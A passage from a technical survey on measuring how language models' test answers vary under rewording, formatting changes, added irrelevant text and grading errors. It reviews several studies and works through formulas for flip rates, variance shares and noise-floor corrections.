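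Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have further sources of random variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a coding agent twice on the same web development tasks at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. With a different model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) switched. Sometimes a test server started slowly, a command timed out, or the computer listed files in a different order. The paper attributes the switches to the tools rather than the model's choice of words, but the Feynman experiment suggests that the model could have contributed too. The scoring also inflated the rates. A project stopped at the first task that the agent failed twice, and all later tasks counted as failures, so one early accident could change the results of a whole series of tasks. These rates are a poor guide to how much a chatbot's exam answers vary, because a chatbot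 answering an exam question uses no such tools.

When answers change more often than the baseline disagreement rate, a tester can conclude that the edit had some effect, but may still misidentify the reason. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed its answer on 14.1% when the researchers only paraphrased a sentence, so the gender swap had no detectable extra effect. They recommend comparing any targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. When they reexamined an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 such comparisons were statistically significant.

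Equal flip rates don't rule out bias, because a paraphrase might push answers in all directions while a gender swap pushes them consistently in one. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether answers shifted in a consistent direction, and found a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

### Grading errors that look like changed answers

Grading errors can also make a model seem sensitive to wording when its answers have not changed. For example, a reworded instruction may lead the model to write "the third option" when the grading program accepts only "(C)". In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from such errors.

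One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, placing every question in 12 templates that varied the instructions, the labels on the options and the requested form of the answer. One template asked for "I have chosen option [choice]", for example, while another numbered the options and ended with "Response:". The researchers graded the results both by the rigid methods common at the time and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the options. For questions about stories, it counted matching words, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the official answer was "50 years".

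The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid grading, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, had an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, its average accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Since 25% is no better than guessing, it is much more likely that the grading method failed under some templates than that those templates made the model so much worse at answering science questions.

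The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2 under the model judge, but this can't be right. Twelve scores with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, seven times the reported figure. The paper's results table supports the smaller spread, with a mean of 0.9027 and a standard deviation of 0.0046.

Model rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Three students also graded the answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, with each question answered by one model under all 12 templates.

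| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid grading | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions always right or always wrong, human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
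| SimpleQA (short facts) | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations cover four models on each of the first four benchmarks and all seven on the last two. On MATH, the rule-based grader could recognize equivalent formulas and using a model judge instead made almost no difference, so a good rule-based grader can work as well as a model judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of grading. Their evidence is convincing for average scores on the easier tests but much weaker for individual answers. On GPQA, human graders found that answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates for only 52% of the sampled questions. Rigid answer matching can't explain that inconsistency, because people did the grading. The ranking on GPQA also remained unsteady when a model judged the answers.

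If each answer had a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual one, all 12 would agree on only 54% of questions, so the 48% does not mean that the model changed its answer half the time. The GPQA result could mean that the model changed its answer occasionally on most questions or often on some of them. Chance may also account for part of the result, because the researchers assumed that temperature 0 would give the same output each time and didn't repeat identical prompts.

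Their conclusion also applies only to templates. They changed the instructions and layout around each question but not the question itself, so they didn't test whether typos or paraphrases in the question matter. Romanou and colleagues did edit the questions, and found that performance fell further as they added more edits of the same type.

A model judge can introduce errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 percentage points when it graded its own answers, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the grading. Both judges only had to match a reply to a known answer, which is much easier than marking an essay.

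Testers need a rule for replies with no clear answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked 20 model configurations to decide legal disputes and put only the winner's name on the last line. They accepted replies that added words such as "Final answer" or slightly misspelled the name, as long as the winner was clear. They discarded 35 of about 24,000 replies, all from small models, because no winner was explicit. So few exclusions could hardly affect the results. But if one wording produces many more unclear replies than another, discarding them could hide a real effect, so testers should count them separately for each wording.

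Suttle and Lillis also noticed that the name on the last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. An extraction program would record that name as a clear answer without flagging the contradiction. A person should therefore read a sample of both the replies the program recorded as changed and those it couldn't read.

### When the wrong format is a failure

A grader that ignores format is suitable for testing what a model knows. A law student using a chatbot to study the hearsay rule can understand "C" and "the third option" equally well. Format matters more when another program has to use the reply. A school's marking system that expects a number from 0 to 20 can't record "a solid B", even if the grade is fair.

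Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured sensitivity to wording separately from random variation. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return each answer as JSON, a strict text format that programs can read. They ran one prompt and three paraphrases with identical requirements three times each.

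When researchers paraphrased the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the same category but often broke the JSON format. Under the original prompt, 98.6% of its replies contained valid JSON. Under one paraphrase, only 31.2% did, though the category matched its original choice in 94.1% of cases. In one reply about golf's Ryder Cup, the model correctly answered "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list, which made the JSON invalid. Chance can't explain the drop, because when the researchers repeated the original prompt three times, the model was consistent about producing valid JSON for 98.4% of the items. Mistral-7B produced valid JSON in at least 96% of its replies under all four prompts.

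The result also depends on how strictly the tester defines the format. The instructions asked for JSON and nothing else. Although 98.6% of Qwen's replies to the original prompt contained valid JSON, only 13.6% contained no other text. A program that can find JSON inside a longer reply would accept nearly all of them, while one that can't would reject most. Before seeing the results, testers should choose the definition that matches the program that will read the replies.

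Separate marks for each reply's answer and format are best. A single combined score would make Qwen seem to have lost the ability to recognize sports stories. If the tester graded only the category, a developer might deploy the model in a system that would reject more than two-thirds of its replies after a minor rewording of the prompt.

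## Calculating robustness

Grading produces a table with a row for each question and a column for each wording. The same table can make a model look steady or erratic, depending on the calculation. In this invented example, a model answered five questions, once in the original wording and once in each of three variants that keep the same correct answer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

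| Question | Original | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

In the formulas below, n is the number of items, sᵢⱼ is the score on item i under wording j, and aⱼ is the accuracy under wording j, with j = 0 for the original. Δᵢ is item i's average score over the variants minus its original score. The worst-hit tenth contains m items, where m is n/10 rounded up. B is the variance between items and W is the variance within them.

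| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | How much does this variant lower the score? | a₀ − aⱼ | A: 20 points; B and C: 0 |
| Spread | How far can the choice of wording move the score? | highest aⱼ − lowest aⱼ | 20 points |
| Flip rate | On how many items does this variant change the result? | (items with sᵢⱼ ≠ sᵢ₀) / n | A: 20%; B and C: 40% |
| Right throughout | How many items does the model get right however they are worded? | (items with sᵢⱼ = 1 for every j) / n | 40% |
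| Mean absolute change | How far does an average item move, up or down? | (abs Δ₁ + … + abs Δₙ) / n | 33 points |
| Worst-tenth loss | How bad is the damage where it is worst? | −(sum of the m lowest Δᵢ) / m | 67 points |
| Variance share | How much of the variation comes from wording? | W / (B + W) | 73% |

### Scores for the whole test

Variant B has no accuracy drop, but two of the five results changed. Q4 went from right to wrong and Q5 from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in the accuracy drop, which subtracts gains from losses, but the flip rate counts both. The accuracy drop is enough to show whether rewording an exam would change the score, but the flip rate matters to a student who needs the answer to Q4.

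The spread is the difference between the scores on the best and worst wordings, including the original. Some researchers instead report the largest drop, from the original to the worst variant, which is smaller than the spread whenever a variant raises the score. Romanou and colleagues report both. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on six tests with the original prompts, 76.8% when they padded the prompts with quotation marks and 80.1% when they padded them with spaces. The largest drop was 1.9 points and the spread was 3.3.

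Both figures grow with the number of wordings tested, even if wording has no effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, however they are worded. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a tester tries 20 wordings, the worst will score about 84% on average and the best about 95%, a spread of about 11 points. With two wordings, the spread will average 3.4 points.

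Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the same effect when searching for the best prompt. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each on the group of comments where it was least accurate. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points. To estimate the effect of luck, they used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new sets of examples at random from the test. For each set, they subtracted every prompt's observed gain from its gain on the new set and recorded the largest difference. These differences averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt had done no better than chance. A tester can use the same calculation for the largest drop among many variants.

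Using the worst group's score also roughly tripled the gain expected by chance, compared with scoring the whole test. Marchenko and Somov suggest averaging the worst quarter of the groups as a less noisy alternative. With 20 variants, that would mean averaging the worst five.

A minimum can also understate an improvement. In a test of six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. The minimum rose by only 2.4 points, because German then had the lowest accuracy. Developers who try to improve a model's score on its worst prompt wording should therefore also report the change on that wording.

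### Scores for individual items

The model answered only Q1 and Q2 correctly under all four wordings, which is 40% of the items, although it scored at least 60% on each wording. Adding wordings can lower the share of items answered correctly under every wording but can't raise it, so this share isn't comparable between studies that used different numbers of wordings.

The flip rate can count either changes in correctness or changes in the chosen answer. The worked table records only right and wrong, so it misses a move from one wrong option to another. For example, if the model wrongly chose option B for Q5 originally and wrongly chose option D under variant A, its score would stay the same even though its answer changed. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a tester can count only changed answers.

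To find the mean absolute change, the tester first calculates Δ for each item. The model answered Q3 correctly in its original form and in two of the three variants, so its change is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The change is −2/3 for Q4, +2/3 for Q5 and zero for the other two items. The five changes average −1/15, which is the 6.7-point fall in average accuracy, while their absolute values average 1/3, which is the mean absolute change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) introduced this measure as "instability" in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

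Here the result equals the average of the three flip rates, as it always does when each prompt runs once. The two measures can differ when the tester repeats prompts and uses the share of right answers as an item's score. If a model gets a question right half the time under every wording, its expected flip rate is 50% but its true change is zero. The change is the fairer measure because the wording had no effect. However, the formula averages over variants before taking the absolute value, so if one variant raises an item's score from 50% to 100% and another lowers it from 50% to 0%, the result is also zero.

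The worst-tenth loss is the average loss among the tenth of items with the largest losses. A tenth of five items rounds up to one, so here it is Q4's loss of 67 points. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 500 questions, which puts 50 in the worst tenth. The measure is useful when a few severe failures matter more than the average, such as when advising people on their legal rights.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compares the spread for the whole test with the average spread for single items. Q3, Q4 and Q5 each range from 0 to 1, so the average item has a spread of 60 points, against 20 for the whole test. A fixed ranking of good and bad wordings therefore can't explain 1 − 20/60, or 67%, of the items' spread. This share averaged 54% in Sadrieh's experiments with four models, so using the single best prompt for all questions would leave much of the instability.

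### The share of variance due to wording

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ones. The model got 15 of the 20 answers right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

- **Between items.** The five items average 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. The variance of these averages is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) / 5 = 0.05.
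- **Within items.** Across the four wordings, the items have variances of 0, 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.1375.

Wording therefore accounts for 0.1375 / 0.1875, or 73%. Only 0.0075 of the 0.1375 comes from variant A being harder overall, and the rest comes from different wordings affecting different questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to separate differences between questions from chance in a model's answers. Romanou and colleagues apply it to reworded prompts and call the resulting share a brittleness score.

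The share of variance that is within items can be high even for a model that is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four wordings each. It gets 96 questions right in every wording and misses each of the other four in one wording. It is right 99% of the time, and its total variance is 0.0099, of which 0.0075 is within items, so the share is 76%. A second model misses the same four questions in the same way, but gets 46 of the others right in every wording and 50 wrong in every wording. Its variance within items is also 0.0075, but its total variance is 0.2499, so the share is 3%. The two models are equally unstable, so testers should report the variance within items as well as the share.

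When Romanou and colleagues combine several tests, they add up the variances before dividing, which keeps tests with near-perfect scores from dominating. If the two cases above were one model's results on two tests, the combined share would be 6%, whereas averaging the two shares would give 39%. Romanou and colleagues interpret high shares on MMLU and GPQA as a sign of saturation. That explanation fits a test that models have nearly mastered, but inconsistent guessing could produce the same high share on a test that is still hard for a model.

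A single run of each prompt can't separate the effect of wording from chance. If somebody shuffled the 15 ones and five zeros at random among the 20 cells of the worked table, the share would average 15/19, or 79%. The 73% is therefore no evidence that wording had any effect. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt once, and accordingly treat their shares as upper limits. For repeated runs, they give a formula with three parts:

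total variance = between items + between wordings of an item + between runs of the same prompt

The run-to-run part is half the baseline disagreement, which counts only switches between right and wrong. If identical prompts disagreed 10% of the time in the worked example, this part would be 0.05. With four wordings, three-quarters of it (0.0375) would fall within items, and the rest would affect the items' averages. Wording would then account for 0.1375 − 0.0375 = 0.10, or 53% of the total.

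### Subtracting the noise floor

The mean absolute change and the worst-tenth loss also tend to be above zero even when wording has no effect. Taking absolute values stops random rises and falls from cancelling, and the worst tenth will include items whose scores fell by chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time under any wording. If a tester runs the original 20 times and the variants 20 times in total, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

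Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor and subtract it. They placed long strings of meaningless made-up words before exam questions. Each question ran 20 times without such a string and twice with each of ten different strings. They then simulated an experiment in which the strings had no effect:

1. For each question, draw 20 results at random from the unchanged runs, allowing repeats, and treat them as the original.
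2. Draw ten pairs of results from the same unchanged runs and treat them as the ten variants.
3. Calculate the measure from these simulated results.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the noise floor.

The table shows the correction for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points.

| Measure | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
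| Worst-tenth loss | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

About half of each observed figure could have arisen without any effect from the added text.

Subtraction is only a rough correction. If a question's success rate really falls by 50 points, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so there is little to subtract. For a cleaner measure of the worst-tenth loss, Zhang and colleagues also used half the runs to choose the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the first half did not inflate the result. This gave 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The method gave a higher figure than subtraction in 31 of 32 combinations of model and test, which suggests that subtraction usually removes too much. The 12.0 is probably still a little low, because the worst-hit questions can't be identified perfectly from half the runs.

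The noise floor accounts for chance in the model's answers but not in the selection of questions. To estimate how much a result depends on that selection, a tester has to resample the questions, as Marchenko and Somov did.

### When a model has little room to fall

A model can't lose points on questions it already gets wrong. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. After noise correction, its mean absolute change was 1.0 point and its worst-tenth loss was 5.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, where it scored 78%, the corresponding figures were 4.3 and 19.7 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the smaller figures on Humanity's Last Exam may partly reflect the model's low accuracy there.

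The worked table shows the same effect if we add a sixth question that the model answers incorrectly under all four wordings. The mean absolute change falls from 33 to 28 points and the variance share from 73% to 49%, although the model's answers to the other five questions haven't changed.

To solve this, Sadrieh calculates within-item variance only for items that the model gets right under at least one wording. That removes the sixth question and restores the original figure. However, it also keeps items that the model got right by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of getting an item right at least once in four attempts, and the item then counts as one that the model can solve but answers inconsistently. Testers who use this restriction should say how many items it removed and what score guessing would produce.

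### Measuring the response to answer-changing changes

For answer-changing changes, staying the same is the error, so the tester has to count successful changes. Chen and colleagues give a formula for "change alignment" that counts every case where the model's answer differs from its original one:

change alignment = (cases where the new answer ≠ the old answer) / (all altered cases)

This rewards a move to another wrong answer. Suppose a tester alters one material fact in each of five criminal cases:

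| Case | Correct offense, before → after | Model's answer, before → after | Answer changed | Right after | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theft → fraud | theft → fraud | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | theft → robbery | theft → fraud | yes | no | no |
| 3 | theft → none | theft → theft | no | no | no |
| 4 | fraud → theft | theft → theft | no | yes | no |
| 5 | robbery → theft | fraud → robbery | yes | no | no |
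| Share | | | 60% | 40% | 20% |

In case 2, the new fact might be that the thief threatened the owner with a knife. If the model then changes its answer to fraud, it is wrong, but the formula counts the change as a success. Random variation also raises the score, because a model that often gives different answers to identical prompts will also change its answer here.

Chen and colleagues also report a stricter measure, statute correctness, which requires the model to name exactly the laws that apply after the change. The model scores 40% on this measure. Their appendix describes change alignment differently, as an average score on altered cases, so readers can't tell which definition produced the published figures.

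Checking only the new answer still gives the model credit for case 4, where it said "theft" both times and the altered facts happened to make that right. Requiring a right answer both before and after the change excludes case 4 and leaves a score of 20%. That score depends on ordinary accuracy as well as on how the model responds to the change, since a model that knows little law will fail both times. To separate the two, a tester can look only at the cases the model got right at first. The model reached the new correct answer in one of those three cases.

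When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question switches, a model that changes its answer is either right both times or wrong both times. Counting every change as a success would therefore reward a model for being wrong both times.

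## What wording, format and irrelevant text do to general test scores

Small changes in wording or layout usually move a leading model's overall score by a few percentage points at most, though heavy typos can lower it by more. Weaker models can lose 20 points. Even when the overall score stays the same, a model may do much better on some questions and much worse on others. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science and logic.

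### Typos, padding and added instructions

Romanou and colleagues ran eight models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, GPQA and MathQA, and made 15 changes to the questions. The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word edits:** typos, missing small words such as "of", merged words, split words and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
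- **Additions:** a persona for the model, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new words, new sentence structure or free rewriting.

For each group, the paper reports the change that lowered a model's average score the most. The table gives these drops in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the paper's detailed results, counts all 15 changes equally.

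| Model | Original accuracy | Word edits | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases | Average of the four | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

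Llama 3.1 8B looks more than twice as fragile as GPT-5 when the four worst changes are averaged, but only slightly more fragile when all 15 are. This is because quotation marks and the persona caused most of the Llama model's losses, and they are two of the four changes in the first average but only two of the 15 in the second.

The word edits were also severe. The typo program gave every word a 50% chance of an error, far above the one word in eight at which Hu and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall. Claude's 4.3-point loss from typos is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform when a user mistypes a word or two.

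GPT-5's accuracy was between 68.3% and 70.4% after each of ten very different changes, including spaces around punctuation, a persona and free paraphrasing. With padding, it was between 73.2% and 74.8%, close to the original 74.0%. Ten unrelated edits seem unlikely to do almost the same harm, so something else about those runs may have differed. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, which makes this hard to rule out.

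The models could reason before answering, but the scoring counted only the final letter and missed changes from one wrong letter to another. The averages also depend on which six tests the researchers chose. When they resampled the tests, the 95% interval for the loss from word edits ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap too much to tell from the table which model loses less accuracy on misspelled text.

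Romanou and colleagues found that working step by step made Claude only slightly more robust to typos, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without step-by-step working, a drop of 2.79 points, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, a drop of 2.38. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. The smaller figures pool all the questions instead of averaging across tests, and they leave out questions where the program could not find an answer. Some of the larger drop may therefore have come from answers the program could not read.

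Word edits to programming exercises cut the share Qwen3 32B solved from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code. A program that spells a variable "numbe r" won't run, even if the logic is right.

### Nonsense before the question

Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before unchanged test questions. They tested eight models on four tests, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any test. The table shows results for four of the models on 190 GPQA questions. The changes are in percentage points, and the last two columns have the noise floor subtracted.

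| Model | Accuracy without the nonsense | Change in accuracy | Mean absolute change | Worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the 19 questions it handled worst. That alone would lower its overall score by 5.3 points, so gains on other questions must have offset part of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better overall with the nonsense text but lost 21.5 points on the tenth of questions it handled worst.

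The type of new error GPT-5.4 made depended on the test. Another model classified 62% of those on MMLU-Pro as faulty calculation and 96% of those on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, as wrong facts.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00. Any two models' 50 worst-hit questions had about eight in common, compared with about five expected by chance. Random variation can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.87 across two halves of its runs. Testers therefore can't assume that questions fragile for one model are fragile for another.

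**Text length.** Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tenth loss kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so a test with short text is a poor guide to which answers a long document will affect.

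Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with ordinary text, using random web pages and a history of unrelated questions and answers, and found similar problems. The question history produced the largest mean absolute change, perhaps because it most resembled the task.

**Reasoning effort.** Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced its worst-tenth loss on MMLU-Pro, but going from medium to high brought no further reduction. At high effort, most calculation errors disappeared, but the model still sometimes misread the problem or applied the wrong rule. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tenth loss from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, because extra reasoning can correct calculations more easily than it can supply missing facts.

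This benefit looks much larger than the one that Romanou and colleagues found, partly because the two studies measured different things. The nonsense did not change GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so measuring only the accuracy drop would have shown no loss for the working to reduce. Typos also damage the question itself, whereas the nonsense leaves its wording intact.

Training a model to act as a chatbot can make it both more accurate and less stable. On MMLU, with 1,000 tokens of added text, the chatbot version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5%, compared with 58.5% for the version without that training. Its worst-tenth loss was also larger, at 40.7 points compared with 24.5. Part of this increase may be because the chatbot version had more correct answers to lose.

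### Why some studies find much larger effects

Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of swapping in synonyms and changing sentence structure across 23 models. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions that a model judge marks out of 50 points.

| Test | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from sentence structure |
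|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (marks out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. The results on SQuAD support the simpler explanation that lost terminology caused much of the gap on MMLU. On SQuAD, the rewriting model had to keep the answer's wording, and the two kinds of edit lowered scores by similar amounts. On MMLU, it also replaced words in the answer options, as in the question about Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

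Eleven models scored above 75% on the original MMLU, and each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points when the questions were reworded with synonyms. Such similar losses also suggest that the rewording spoiled some questions, because spoiling a fixed share of them would lower every good model's score by about the same amount. Kostić and colleagues report no check that the rewritten questions kept their meaning. Romanou and colleagues had people rate a sample of their paraphrases, and Llama 3.3 70B lost only 0.8 points on average over six tests with their synonym version, compared with 9.3 points on the MMLU questions rewritten by Kostić and colleagues. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of synonyms that preserve a question's meaning.

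Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is partly because the smallest models had few points to lose. One of them scored 13% on the original questions, which is worse than guessing. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

The largest effects in this group come from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including commas, brackets and line breaks. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7% with "&" and 52.0% with a line break. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with "?" and 78.6% with "@".

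These are gaps between the best and worst of 30 attempts, so they are larger than the effect of a typical choice. For the three small models in the study, the standard deviation across characters was between 3.7 and 6.0 points. The gap also varied by test, and for Qwen2.5 7B it was 23.5 points on MMLU but only 1.8 on ARC-Challenge.

The set-up probably made the models do worse than they could. Kostić and colleagues measured 62.8% for the same Llama on MMLU without worked examples, well above its best score with any of the 30 characters. With GPT-4o, Su and colleagues found that the standard program could not read the replies correctly, so they had to write their own rules for finding the letter. Hua and colleagues' objection that grading errors can look like sensitivity therefore applies strongly to GPT-4o's 45.6-point gap. Su and colleagues' results support keeping the separator fixed when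 comparing models, but they are a poor estimate of how much punctuation affects a chatbot's knowledge.

### When rankings change

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that paraphrasing test questions lowered most models' scores but left their ranking largely intact. The ranking may matter more than the exact scores to someone choosing between models. The study used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and tested 34 models. On average, models gave more than one answer across the original and its paraphrases for 15–30% of the questions on each test. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

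The study compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. τ was above 0.9 on all six tests.

That stability is due in large part to the wide spread in the models' average accuracy, which ranged from 24% to 87%. Losing a few points can't push a model at 80% below one at 40%. The number of models also matters, because 34 models form 561 pairs, and τ would still be 0.9 if 28 pairs switched order. The study also used each model's median score over 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings, which reduces the effect of any unlucky phrase.

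Romanou and colleagues reached a less reassuring result with six open models. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two neighbors, and some swaps may be due to chance because each prompt was run only once. One swap between neighbors would lower τ to 0.87 with six models but only to 0.996 with 34, so the two findings are less contradictory than they seem.

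Some of the switches in rank were large, however. Qwen3 8B averaged 78.5% on the original questions and Qwen3 4B averaged 75.7%, but with quotation marks around the text, the 8B model fell to 62.0% and the 4B model to 68.5%. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

A large drop in scores need not change the ranking of models if all their scores fall equally. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms caused the biggest losses on MMLU, but the ranking barely changed (rank correlation τ = 0.98). The ranking changed more on SQuAD, where τ was 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for changes to sentence structure, although the losses were smaller. Eleven of the 23 models scored between 87% and 92% on SQuAD, so small differences in their losses could move a model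 several places. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed.

Su and colleagues make the strongest claim about rankings, that changing one character can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results support this only if each model can be given a different character. When the three small models share the same character, Llama never comes first under any of the 30 tested, but a tester could still decide whether Qwen or Gemma wins by choosing which one is used.

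Rankings are thus most likely to change among models with similar scores, which are often the ones buyers and developers need to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 started 4.7 points ahead of GPT-5 and stayed ahead under all 15 changes that Romanou and colleagues tried, but a one-point lead would have been much more likely to disappear.

### What predicts a flip

A model's accuracy gives some idea of how often rewording a question will change its answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to every paraphrase of 0.79 among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and −0.51 among smaller models. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every test, as if they all chose the same option number each time, which would make them perfectly consistent.

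Predicting which answers will flip is harder. Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's answers to 1,690 questions. They measured its uncertainty about each question by the variance of its results on the original prompt, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This variance is highest when the model is right half the time.

When Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and the size of the change on separate runs, the correlation between them was 0.21. They estimate that, with so few runs per question, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Using the same runs for both measurements had given a correlation of 0.66, but this was inflated because chance produces the largest apparent changes on the questions that look uncertain.

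The remaining correlation is modest but seems real. A question at 50% has more room to move in both directions than one at 99%, and that alone could have produced the correlation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and again found a correlation of 0.21.

The nonsense was about as likely to help as to hurt on uncertain questions. Three models also marked questions that seemed unclear or incomplete, but their marks had practically no correlation with the size or direction of the change.

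A tester who has repeated the original prompts can use this to choose which questions to test further, starting with those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Questions it always gets right still need some checks, because a correlation of 0.21 is weak and a confident answer could still change.

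## Tests of legal knowledge, interpretation and judgment

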